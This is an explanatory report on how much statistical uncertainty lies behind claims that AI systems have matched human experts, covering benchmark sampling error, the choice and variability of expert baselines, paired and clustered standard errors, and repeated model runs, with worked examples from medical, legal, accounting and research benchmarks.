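# How much uncertainty sits behind claims that AI has matched human experts

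## What it means to say that AI has matched human experts

A parity claim is a statement that an AI system performs as well as a stated group of human experts on a stated kind of task. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) made one in November 2026, reporting that current AI models "reach expert-level performance on two medical benchmarks". A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. In one of the two, PubMedQA, a model reads the abstract of a medical study, without its conclusion, and answers the study's question with yes, no or maybe. The best of fourteen models, Qwen 3.7 Plus, agreed with the answer key on 81.6% of 500 questions, compared with an expert score of 78.0%.

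Both figures are estimates from samples. Nananukul and Kejriwal computed a range of 78.0% to 84.8% for the model but give none for the expert. Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022), in *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, list the same expert score of 78.0%, also without a range. The score comes from Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019), who built the question set and described the result in *PubMedQA* as "single human performance". That person was one of two M.D. candidates, and the labels on which the two agreed became the answer key. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, also scored 78.0%, with a range of 74.2% to 81.4%. The range for one person answering the same 500 questions should be at least that wide, and wider if the score is meant to represent medical experts in general.

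Nananukul and Kejriwal are more careful in their text than in their heading. They call the lead on PubMedQA marginal. They consider expert-level performance firmly established only on questions from the US medical licensing exam, where the best models scored 94.7% against an expert score of 87.0%. They conclude that models did not reach expert level on a set of Indian entrance-exam questions, where the best models trailed the experts by 6.2 percentage points.

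### Scores, intervals and p-values

A score is the share of tasks that an AI or a person gets right, or the average mark where tasks carry marks. The true score is the average that the same AI would reach over every task of that kind. Nobody observes it. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that comes from having only a sample. For a share *p* of correct answers on *n* independent tasks it is

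√( *p* (1 − *p*) / *n* ).

An AI that gets 140 of 200 tasks right scores 70%. The standard error of that score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.032, or about 3.2 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side, from 64% to 76%. The 95% is how often intervals computed this way contain the true score over repeated samples. If a hundred laboratories each drew 200 fresh tasks and computed an interval, about 95 of the intervals would contain the true score, but no laboratory could tell whether its own did.

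Because *n* is under a square root in the formula, halving the width of the interval takes four times as many tasks. The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. Two hundred questions about 20 patients usually provide less information than 200 questions about 200 patients, since anyone who misreads a patient's case is likely to miss several questions about that patient.

Suppose the experts' true score on these tasks is exactly 75%, five points above the AI's observed score. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were really no difference, and here it is about 0.10. Researchers conventionally call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is below 0.05, so they would report no significant difference between this AI and the experts. Yet the interval still reaches down to 64%, eleven points below the experts. A high p-value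 is therefore weak evidence of parity, though parity claims often rest on one. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports p = 1.0 for GPT-5 on 24 research papers about microbes and cancer, where counting the model's answers as one of the experts' produced no overall change in how far the experts agreed. Although 1.0 is the highest possible p-value, it does not show how large a difference a test on 24 papers could have missed.

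A leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI systems, and sometimes people, by their score on a benchmark. Even a small difference in score ranks one above another. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 22 points separated the first-place company (1,503) from the fourth (1,481) in March 2026 on Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between two AI systems' answers. On Arena's Elo scale, which comes from chess, that gap means the leader should win about 53 of every 100 votes against the company in fourth.

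### Where the uncertainty comes from

The result of comparing an AI with experts can depend on which tasks the testers sample, which experts they hire, chance variation between the AI's runs, who marks the answers, how the test is set up, and which result the testers report.

Leelawat and Griffin (2026), in *Watson & Holmes*, separately measured the uncertainty that comes from the tasks, the people and the runs. They adapted a detective board game into a test of 37 questions across eleven written cases, and gave it to five computer science undergraduates and a range of AI models. Two of the models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, took the whole test five times. The researchers expressed each model's score as a percentile of human scores. They then used a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing new random samples from the people, questions or runs they had and recording how far the percentile moved.

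| What was redrawn | GPT-4.1, percentile (95% interval) | GPT-5, percentile (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 53 (45–61) | 98 (96–98) |
| Questions | 53 (34–71) | 98 (90–100) |
| People | 53 (1–82) | 98 (93–100) |
| All three | 53 (0–91) | 98 (86–100) |

The best estimate is that GPT-4.1 performs like the average human, but the data are consistent with almost any other conclusion. Rerunning the model is the easiest remedy but would help least, because most of the uncertainty comes from having tested only five people on 37 questions. Comparison with the same five people supports a fairly strong claim for GPT-5 because its lead was large. It scored 2.10 on a scale that ends at 3, while the best student scored 1.80. Leelawat and Griffin call the top 5% of human scores "expert" level, but no experts took part, and the cutoff for that top 5% comes from fitting a normal curve to the five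 students' scores.

The uncertainty that comes from the judge is harder to quantify. In the detective test, GPT-4.1 marked all the answers, including its own. It gave the same mark as a human marker 87.4% of the time, while human markers agreed with one another 88.6% of the time. This suggests that its marking is reliable for the average answer, but it could still be slightly biased toward answers written in its own style. Multiple-choice tests use an answer key instead of a judge, but keys contain errors too. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that where people disagree about the right answers, scores can be misleadingly low for both human experts and AI models. It recommends reporting results separately according to how certain the right answer is.

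Scores also depend on how the test is set up. Nananukul and Kejriwal asked twelve of their models the questions from their other three benchmarks again without the answer choices, and mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. They did not give experts the open version, so their data cannot show whether people's accuracy would fall as far. The questions are also public, so the models may have seen them before. Given only the answer choices, the strongest models could reconstruct about a quarter of the questions. Models did better on the questions they could reconstruct (88.4% against 81.0% on the rest), but questions that are easy to answer may also be easier to guess. Human scores depend on the test conditions too. In the detective test, students who took 50% longer over a case scored on average 0.60 higher, a large difference given the mean of 1.43. Leelawat and Griffin suspect that their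 bonus for the best player on each case discouraged students who saw little chance of winning it.

Whether AI appears to have matched experts depends partly on which model's result is reported. The PubMedQA comparison uses Qwen 3.7 Plus because it scored highest of fourteen models. Five of the fourteen scored above the expert's 78.0%, one equalled it and eight scored below. The average across all fourteen was 78.1%, so a comparison using the average would have shown a near tie. The top score is probably due in part to luck, but luck may not explain all of it, because Qwen 3.7 Plus also shared first place on two of the other three benchmarks.

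An ordinary error bar, calculated with the square-root formula, reflects the uncertainty from which tasks were sampled. If the AI attempted each task once, the bar also includes most of the randomness in its answers, because a lucky answer and an easy question affect the scores in the same way. It does not include uncertainty from the experts, the judge, the setup or the selection.

Even for tasks, what an interval covers depends on what the analyst counts as one observation. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) compared fifteen models on a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, using 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. Counting every answer separately gave 570,000 observations per model, which made the intervals narrow enough to separate the models cleanly. Neuhof and Benjamini point out that the result holds only for that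 collection of questions and prompts. When they counted each subject as one observation, to learn how the models would compare on new subjects, the intervals overlapped and three different models could have held fourth place. The models' average scores were identical in the two analyses. Most people who read a parity claim want to know about tasks that were not on the test, so the wider intervals are the relevant ones for them.

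### The same questions about schools and hospitals

Statisticians met these problems long before there were AI leaderboards. In the early 1990s the British government began to publish tables of schools by exam results, and New York State published death rates after heart surgery, first by hospital and then by surgeon. A school's results in a given year come from one cohort of pupils, much as a model's score comes from one set of questions, and a surgeon's rate is based on small numbers. If surgeons each perform 200 operations with a true death rate of 3%, the expected number of deaths is six each. By chance alone, about three in ten of them will have either three deaths or fewer, or nine or more, so two equally skilled surgeons could have published rates that differ threefold. Schools and hospitals also differ in whom they admit, much as AI evaluations differ in test setup, and whoever tops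 the table in one year tends to do less well the next. Harvey Goldstein and David Spiegelhalter worked through much of this in the 1990s, and their methods apply to AI with little change. Comparing an AI with an expert is easier in one respect, because both can attempt the same tasks, while two hospitals always treat different patients.

### Uncertainty in both directions

Noise can hide a real AI lead as easily as it can inflate one. Suppose an AI's true score is 78% and the experts' is 74%, and each side attempts a separate set of 200 tasks. The AI will score lower than the experts in about one in six such tests, and its lead will be statistically significant in only about 15% of them.

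Faulty answer keys also tend to shrink a lead. If the key to a set of yes/no questions is wrong on one question in ten, at random, an AI that is truly right 95% of the time scores 86%, and experts who are truly right 85% of the time score 78%. Both scores are too low, and the ten-point lead shrinks to eight. In the PubMedQA comparison, errors in the key may hurt the models more than the expert. All twelve models in the main analysis missed the same 42 of its 500 questions. Across the four benchmarks there were 107 questions that every model missed, and on 94 of them at least eight models agreed on the same answer. Nananukul and Kejriwal had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the 107, and it judged the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous on 65. No clinician has settled whether those judgments are right, and models that learned from similar text can share a mistake. Still, the best model and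 the expert are only 18 questions apart on PubMedQA, and the expert helped to write the key. If both annotators made the same error, the expert is marked right and any model that avoided the error is marked wrong.

### The order of the work

To judge a claim that AI has matched human experts, one first needs to know who the experts were and how uncertain their score is. The next step is to calculate an interval for the AI's true score minus the experts' true score. Tests without an answer key, where people or models judge whose work is better, need separate treatment. One example is GDPval, OpenAI's comparison of AI output with the work of professionals. The next question is how to show that AI and experts are equal. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* raises this question for people with exceptional forecasting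 records. Leaderboards also require intervals on ranks, a correction to the winner's score, and an allowance for many models competing or someone checking the table repeatedly. All of this is needed to work out how many tasks, experts and repeats a claim requires, what its authors should disclose, and which of the claims made so far are justified.

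## Choosing the experts and measuring how uncertain their score is

In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that asks questions about a patient and orders tests before it settles on a diagnosis. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), it named the expected disease in 83% of 304 difficult cases. A Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), describes the system as more than twice as accurate as general physicians. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) gives a larger figure in its title. Both multiples fit the results, because the study had two expert baselines. Physicians scored 36% when they could consult textbooks and online references and 22% when they could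 not, so the system's score was 2.3 times the first baseline and 3.8 times the second.

An expert baseline is the score that a sample of experts got on the tasks, which the AI has to match. Researchers have to decide which experts to recruit, what tools and how much time to give them, and how to combine their scores into one number. In the Microsoft study, access to references changed the baseline by 14 points, while the sampling error in the AI's own score on 304 cases is about four points either way. Whatever the researchers decide, the baseline is still an estimate, usually based on far fewer people than tasks.

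### Who counts as an expert

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had scored in about the top 10% of test takers on a simulated version of the bar exam, which American law graduates take to become lawyers. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Eric Martínez (2024) showed how much that ranking depends on the comparison group. GPT-4's score of 298 out of 400 is near the 90th percentile of people who took the exam in Illinois in February. But many February candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July, and they tend to score lower than other candidates. Martínez estimated that the same score was below the 69th percentile of July candidates, at about the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates, and at about the 48th percentile of those who passed. On the essays alone, GPT-4 was at about the 15th percentile of those who passed.

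GPT-4's score was the same in every comparison. Since only people who pass can practise, a claim about lawyers should use GPT-4's rank among those who passed, which was the 48th percentile, rather than the 90th. Those people had just spent months revising, and a lawyer ten years into practice might do worse on the exam but be much better at the job.

Seniority within a profession matters too. Mercor, a company that sells expert-made data to AI developers, gave four accounting tasks to 12 people it calls junior accountants. They averaged about 37%, according to *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026). All 12 were licensed and they had about five and a half years' experience on average, so many firms would consider them more than junior. The task writers expected junior accountants to average 30% and mid-level ones 55%. These figures are guesses, but they suggest how much the human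 score could have changed if Mercor had recruited accountants of a different seniority.

The choice of expert baseline affects when AI appears to have caught up. OpenAI's o3 passed the 37% average in spring 2025, but if the baseline had been 55%, the first model known to have passed it might have been GPT-5, which scored about 69%. The choice no longer affects the comparison with the best models, since Claude Opus 5 got full marks on all 20 of its attempts.

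The doctors in WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) were generalists, though the title doesn't mention this. The 21 physicians in an earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), came from the US and the UK and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. The cases came from a teaching series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, whose editors choose them for difficulty. Generalists would often refer such patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic to expect any single doctor to master the full range of cases, and they ask whether the AI should be compared with a hospital-like team of generalists and specialists.

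A team of physicians could score much higher than one working alone. In the earlier version, the physicians were right about 20% of the time. If five of them worked on a case separately, and their chances of success were independent, at least one would find the diagnosis 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). A team would reach that figure only if it always recognised the right answer among its members' suggestions. Some cases are probably too hard for nearly any generalist, which would lower the figure further, but a team that included the right specialist might do better. Neither version of the study tested a team, so the results support a claim about individual generalists on hard cases.

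In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose comparing AI with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, rather than with experts. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which the team divides into ten, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. For each ability, testers would report the percentage of the sample that the AI outperforms, with people and AI given the same instructions and tools.

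Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, want the reference group to be everyone in the world. They object that "human-level" currently depends on whichever people were easy to recruit, often students or colleagues. In their system the difficulty of a question is

*L* = −log<sub>*B*</sub>(*p*),

where *p* is the share of the world's people who would answer it correctly and *B* is a base that they estimate separately for each ability. If *B* is 10, one person in ten can answer a level 1 question and one in a thousand can answer a level 3 question. Nobody has given these questions to a sample of the whole world. Romero and colleagues therefore take results from school assessments and open cognitive tests, describe the people who took them to a language model, and have it estimate the worldwide rate. They checked the method by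 predicting the results of a whole sample from those of a subgroup, and the best version had low errors. That is encouraging, but it is a much shorter extrapolation than one from schoolchildren in tested countries to all living adults.

The case for using a general population is partly statistical. A survey firm can randomly sample thousands of adults with a secondary education, but there is no list of people with good research judgment to sample from. However, a general sample contains very few experts. Roughly one American adult in 250 is a physician, so a random sample of 1,000 would include about four. An AI could outperform 99% of that sample at diagnosis and still be worse than nearly every doctor. Such a sample is also least informative about the top of the distribution. If one person in a thousand can solve a problem, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of including nobody who can.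 Burnell and colleagues accept that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to capture the full scope of human ability.

A representative sample of people is a good basis for claims about general ability, but to claim that AI has matched experts, researchers need to test experts. They also need to describe those experts narrowly enough that another laboratory could recruit more of the same kind, for example as "licensed US accountants with three to eight years' experience" rather than "domain experts".

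### Average, median, best or panel

Suppose five experts answer a set of yes/no questions and get 45%, 72%, 78%, 80% and 90% right. Their average is 73%, their median is 78%, and the best of them has 90%. If they vote on each question and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 89% of the time. An AI that scores 82% has beaten the average and the median but lost to the panel and to the best individual. (Real experts tend to stumble on the same hard questions, so a real panel would gain less from voting.)

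The expert with 45% may have misread the instructions or lost interest. One such person lowers the average by several points but hardly affects the median, which is a good reason to prefer the median when some participants may not have tried. But the median varies more from sample to sample. When scores follow a normal distribution, its standard error is about a fifth to a quarter larger than the average's.

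A baseline that uses the best expert's score tends to rise with the number of experts the researchers hired, even if the experts are equally skilled and their scores differ only by luck. If two experts' scores are independent draws from the same normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, the expected distance between them is 2*σ*/√π. The higher score equals the average of the two plus half that distance, so it is expected to exceed the true average by *σ*/√π, or about 0.56 standard deviations. With three experts the expected excess is about 0.85 standard deviations, and it keeps rising as more experts are added.

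| Experts hired | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the average | Expected best score if the average is 60% and the standard deviation is 12 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 70% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 74% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 78% |
| 24 | 1.95 | 83% |

Two laboratories could recruit from the same pool, give the same tasks, and set marks eight points apart because one hired three people and the other ten. The uncertainty of a maximum is also hard to estimate, as Burnell and colleagues point out. A bootstrap that redraws from the experts in the study can never produce a score higher than the best one observed.

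*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used a best-of-several baseline to test skill at designing AI experiments and drawing conclusions from the results. Its experts were 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. Each attempted one of eight research tasks, with at least two people on every task and three on average. The baseline for a task was the best human attempt, though it can be slightly better than any one person's because the calculation uses the least computing time that any expert needed to reach each score.

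Jaffe and Sherburn express the result as a compute multiplier. An AI that reaches the expert baseline's score in half the computing time has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. When they compared only final results, not computing time, its advantage was 1.14, with an interval of 1.01 to 1.31. The researchers averaged each model's six attempts per task instead of taking the best. This is a demanding test for the AI, because it compares a typical AI attempt with the best of about three human attempts.

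The headline number still depends on the three experts. If comparable experts vary in the computing time they need, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of two, the best of three would be about 1.8 times as efficient as a typical expert, and the best of ten about 2.9 times. Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 would then be roughly 4 against a typical expert and 1.4 against the best of ten. Jaffe and Sherburn saw large variation in human performance, so a factor of two is plausible.

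### Tools, time and pay

Nori and colleagues told their physicians not to use search engines, language models or any other outside source, because the journal cases are online and a search could turn up the answer. Some search engines also now add AI-written summaries. But doctors look things up in practice, so a baseline without references understates what they can do. The *Science* version fixed much of this problem by adding physicians who could use textbooks and the internet. Those physicians scored 36%, which is the better baseline for a claim about medical practice.

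The physicians also worked quickly. They had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible during the study period. They averaged 36 cases each and 11.8 minutes per case, or about seven hours each. Twelve minutes is short for a case that an editor picked because it would puzzle readers, and the number of cases gave the physicians little reason to spend longer on each one.

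TasteVal's experts had far more time. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading the relevant research before starting, and the median expert then worked for 67 hours. People and models directed the same AI coding assistant and had the same limit of 40 hours on one advanced chip. A human attempt cost $9,123 on average, counting salary at $119 an hour, compared with $282 for Opus 5.5. The experts did have to get used to an unfamiliar system. An automated monitor rejected more than five of their proposed experiments per attempt, compared with about one for every two attempts by Opus 5.5, mostly because the descriptions lacked detail. These rejections probably did little harm, since they used no computing time and became much rarer as the experts went along.

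Mercor's accountants worked without colleagues to ask and without the knowledge an accountant gains from months of doing a company's books. The tasks contained several easily missed requirements whose effects compounded, so overlooking one number could produce a very low score. One of the task authors thought the traps were realistic but that "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results". If so, the 37% may reflect working alone on unfamiliar files under strict marking more than the quality of the accountants.

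How experts are paid also affects their effort. Experts paid a flat fee per case earn more by working quickly, whereas an hourly rate gives them time to check their work and a bonus for accuracy gives them a reason to be careful. The same experts can therefore score differently in studies that pay differently.

Whether to let experts use AI is now one of the larger choices. Jaffe and Sherburn did not let their experts use it to design experiments or interpret the results. That is right for finding out whether AI can match unaided experts, but a company deciding how to staff a project would also want to know how experts perform with AI. Mercor set out to measure how much AI helps accountants, but the models alone scored perfectly, which left no room for improvement, so it compared AI with unassisted accountants instead.

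### Experts as a sample

A claim about "accountants" or "physicians" covers more people than those who took the test, so the analyst has to treat the test-takers as a sample. Suppose *m* experts each attempt the same *n* tasks. An expert's mark on a task is the sum of the overall average, the expert's general skill, the task's easiness, and an interaction, which is whatever is particular to that expert on that task. The interaction includes a cardiologist's advantage on a heart case, as well as luck on the day.

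Let *σ*<sub>E</sub> be the standard deviation of skill between experts, *σ*<sub>T</sub> the standard deviation of easiness between tasks, and *σ*<sub>ET</sub> that of the interaction. The baseline is the average of all *m* × *n* marks, and its variance, the square of its standard error, is

*σ*<sub>E</sub>²/*m* + *σ*<sub>T</sub>²/*n* + *σ*<sub>ET</sub>²/(*mn*).

Adding tasks increases *n* but does not reduce *σ*<sub>E</sub>²/*m*, so with five experts the standard error cannot fall below *σ*<sub>E</sub>/√5, however many questions they answer.

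The table gives standard errors for experts who average 75% on tasks marked right or wrong. It assumes that skill varies between experts with a standard deviation of 10 points, easiness varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the interaction between expert and task accounts for the rest of the variation. The last column shows the standard error from the square-root formula for a simple share, which treats every answer as independent.

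| Experts | Tasks each | Standard error (points) | Standard error if all answers were independent (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 5.8 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 200 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 4.5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 50 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 200 | 2.7 | 0.7 |

With five experts, increasing the number of tasks from 200 to 2,000 reduces the standard error of their score only from 4.8 points to 4.5. Twenty experts who answer 50 questions each give a more precise baseline than five who answer 200 each, although both groups produce a thousand answers. Five people are also too few to estimate well how much experts vary, so a 95% interval has to extend about 2.8 standard errors to each side instead of the usual two. For five experts and 200 questions, that is 13 points either way. Treating the thousand answers as independent would give less than three points either way.

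Radiology researchers have dealt with this for decades, because radiologists differ a great deal in how they read X-rays. Beam, Layde and Sullivan (1996), in *Variability in the interpretation of screening mammograms by US radiologists*, had 108 radiologists read the mammograms of the same 79 women. The share of cancers caught varied by at least 40 percentage points among the radiologists. The result of a study that tested a new scanner with three radiologists could therefore depend heavily on which radiologists it used.

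The solution was the multi-reader multi-case design, in which several radiologists, the "readers", interpret the same set of cases, ideally with every method that the study compares. The analysis treats both readers and cases as samples from larger populations. Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz (1992) set out an influential method for this analysis in *Receiver operating characteristic rating analysis*. The analyst leaves out one case at a time and recalculates each reader's accuracy to see how much that case contributed to it. The results form a table with a row for each reader and a column for each case, from which the analyst can estimate how much of the variation comes from readers, from cases and from their interaction. The leaving-out step is necessary because radiologists usually measure accuracy with a statistic that is not a simple average over cases. When accuracy is just the share of correct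 answers, each entry in the table is the original mark, and the formula above gives the variance.

With this design, the analyst must also decide whether the interval should generalize to new tasks, new experts or both. In the example with five experts and 200 tasks, the standard error for the same experts on new tasks leaves out *σ*<sub>E</sub>²/*m* and is 1.8 points. For new experts on the same tasks, it leaves out *σ*<sub>T</sub>²/*n* and is 4.6 points. For new experts on new tasks, it is 4.8 points. Parity claims are nearly always about experts in general, but resampling only the tasks would give the 1.8-point standard error.

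The earlier Microsoft study allows a rough calculation of this kind. Its 21 physicians made 764 diagnoses of 56 cases and got 19.9% right. If the diagnoses were independent, the 95% interval would be about 17% to 23%. But the best physician scored 41%, and the best of 21 people is expected to be about 1.9 standard deviations above the average. That suggests a standard deviation of about 11 points between physicians, which contributes 2.4 points to the standard error (11/√21). If case difficulty also had a standard deviation of 20 points, using only 56 cases would contribute another 2.7 (20/√56). Together these give a standard error of 3.6 points and an interval of roughly 13% to 27%.

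This interval is much wider, but it still ends far below the AI's score of about 80%, so chance in the choice of physicians cannot explain the gap. Letting the physicians use references changed their score by more than the sampling error, and specialists might have raised it further. Testing more generalists under the same rules would have made the baseline more precise without making it a better standard for medicine.

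Mercor's baseline is less certain because it rests on only 12 people and four tasks. Individual scores ranged from 0% to about 90%. If the accountants' average scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval for the 37% baseline would run from about 24% to 50%. That range includes the 30% that the task authors expected of a junior accountant, but not the 55% they expected at mid-level. The interval also covers only these four tasks. If tasks of this type vary in difficulty with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error for accounting tasks in general rises from about 6 points to more than 9. A perfect AI score is above all of these figures, but which model first overtook accountants is much less clear than it looks on a chart with a single line at 37%.

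In TasteVal no expert attempted more than one task, so adding a task would also mean adding experts. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated the interval of 1.15 to 4.37 with a bootstrap that redraws the tasks and the AI's runs but leaves the experts' results on each task as they were. The interval still reflects most of the uncertainty from having about three experts per task, because redrawing the tasks also changes which experts are included. If the recruits for one task happened to be weak, the AI's multiplier on that task will be unusually high, and this appears in the bootstrap as variation between tasks.

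The interval does not account for anything that shifts the experts' scores on all eight tasks in the same direction. Examples include using the best of three attempts instead of the best of ten, the ban on AI help, and the pool of recruits. If the strongest experimenters at the leading laboratories were too busy to take part, the baseline would be too low on every task, and redrawing would not reveal the error.

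## Putting an interval on the gap between the AI and the experts

A parity claim is about the gap, which is the AI's true score minus the experts' true score. Papers and leaderboards more often give each score its own interval, and readers then check whether the two overlap. That check misses real differences. Suppose an AI gets 78% on 250 tasks and an expert gets 70% on a different 250 tasks of the same kind. The AI's 95% interval runs from 72.9% to 83.1% and the expert's from 64.3% to 75.7%, so they overlap by almost three points. But the standard error of the gap is

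√(SE<sub>AI</sub>² + SE<sub>E</sub>²) = √(2.6² + 2.9²) = 3.9 points,

which is less than the sum of the two standard errors, because the AI is unlikely to have been very lucky on the same occasion that the expert was very unlucky. The 95% interval for the gap is 0.3 to 15.7 points. It excludes zero, so the difference is statistically significant. If the two standard errors are equal and the intervals just touch, the p-value is about 0.006, far below the usual 0.05.

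Comparing the AI's interval with a single expert score has the opposite fault, because it treats the expert's score as exact. In the PubMedQA comparison, the best model's interval of 78.0% to 84.8% starts at the expert's 78.0%, which makes the lead look borderline. If the expert's score also has sampling error, and the two errors are independent, the interval for the 3.6-point gap runs from −1.4 to 8.6 points.

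### When both attempt the same tasks

The errors are usually not independent if the AI and the expert answer the same questions. A hard set of questions lowers both scores, and much of that effect cancels when one subtracts them. Suppose the AI and the expert in the first example had attempted the same 250 tasks, with these results:

| | Expert right | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 160 | 35 |
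| AI wrong | 15 | 40 |

The scores are still 78% and 70%. For each task *i*, let *d<sub>i</sub>* be the AI's mark minus the expert's, which is 1 on 35 tasks, −1 on 15 and 0 on the other 200. If several experts attempted each task, *d<sub>i</sub>* is the AI's mark minus their average. The standard error of the gap is then

*s<sub>d</sub>* / √*n*,

where *s<sub>d</sub>* is the standard deviation of the differences and *n* the number of tasks. Here it is 2.8 points, and the interval for the gap narrows to between 2.5 and 13.5 points. With separate sets of tasks, each side would need almost twice as many to match that. An equivalent formula, which needs only summary figures, is

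√(SE<sub>AI</sub>² + SE<sub>E</sub>² − 2*r* SE<sub>AI</sub> SE<sub>E</sub>),

where *r* is the correlation between the two sets of marks, about 0.5 in this example.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired differences to AI developers, who at the time seldom reported any uncertainty on question-and-answer tests. Its four other recommendations are to report standard errors, adjust them for related questions, run the model several times to reduce noise, and calculate beforehand whether a test is large enough to detect the difference of interest. Miller calls the gain from pairing "free" because even unrelated models tend to do poorly on the same questions. An AI and a physician may overlap less in the questions they do poorly on than two AI models do, and pairing would then narrow the interval less.

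On PubMedQA, the best model got 18 more questions right than the expert. Whether that lead is significant depends on how many questions only one of them got right. The paired interval excludes zero only if there were 84 or fewer such questions, and there would be about 160 if the model's errors were unrelated to the expert's. The two averages don't show how many there were, so checking a parity claim requires the marks for each question.

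This kind of paired interval covers new tasks but not new experts, so it leaves out the uncertainty from differences in skill between experts.

### Questions that share a source

The paired formula still assumes independent tasks, but many tests ask several questions about one passage, one patient or one company. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which comes from the social sciences. For the gap, it is

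(1/*n*) √( Σ<sub>*c*</sub> ( Σ<sub>*i* in *c*</sub> (*d<sub>i</sub>* − *d̄*) )² ),

where *d̄* is the average difference and *c* runs over the clusters, meaning the groups of related questions. One first adds up the deviations from the average within each cluster and only then squares them. If the AI tends to do unusually well or badly on a whole passage, the deviations accumulate and the standard error grows. If the questions are unrelated, most of the deviations cancel.

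Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that accounting for clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics questions in several languages, but only from 0.46 to 0.51 on RACE-H, another reading test. Miller concluded that the intervals Meta had published for its Llama 3 models on reading tests were probably too narrow.

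A rule from survey sampling predicts how much clustering costs. With *m* questions per cluster, the variance of a score is larger by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *ρ* is the correlation between results on two questions from the same cluster. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the rule on school mathematics problems that test writers had generated from templates. Qiu had a small AI model answer the problems, then repeatedly drew sets of 100. When each problem came from a different template, the scores of these sets had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When the 100 problems came from ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, so with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, and by the rule 100 problems from ten templates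 are worth only about 13 independent ones.

Clustering reduces precision much less when the questions in a cluster have less in common. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. The correlation within a project was typically about 0.03, and 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 random ones. Once Qiu allowed for how hard other AI systems had found each task, the correlation fell to about 0.01. If people and AI find the same projects hard, pairing should also remove much of the clustering in comparisons with experts.

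Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few clusters. Qiu also computed intervals by redrawing whole templates or projects from the test. These contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two projects and never with one, since a single project gives no information about how projects differ. Estimating *ρ* from earlier results and widening the ordinary interval to match worked much better. On the mathematics problems, those intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time.

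This matters for expert-written tests because their writers tend to reuse realistic cases, which are expensive to build. The full accounting benchmark in Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* has 100 tasks set in ten fictional businesses. If *ρ* were 0.2, those tasks would give about as much precision as 36 independent ones.

### Repeated runs and the choice of unit

Running an AI again on the same task reduces only the uncertainty from its own randomness. If the AI makes *K* attempts at each of *n* tasks, the variance of its average score is

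(*V*<sub>task</sub> + *V*<sub>run</sub>/*K*) / *n*,

where *V*<sub>task</sub> is how much its chance of success varies between tasks and *V*<sub>run</sub> is the average variance between attempts at one task. The table uses an example of Miller's, in which the AI's chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across tasks, and applies it to a test of 50 tasks.

| Runs per task | Answers | Standard error (points) | Standard error if every answer were a new task (points) |
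|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 250 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 4.1 | 0.7 |

The first few repeats reduce the standard error usefully, but no number of them can bring it below 4.1 points. The right procedure is to average the runs for each task, then calculate the standard error from the 50 averages. Miller advises against the shortcut of lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. At the lowest setting, the AI may always pass a task that it would otherwise pass 60% of the time. This removes the variation between runs but increases the variation between tasks, and can also change the average score.

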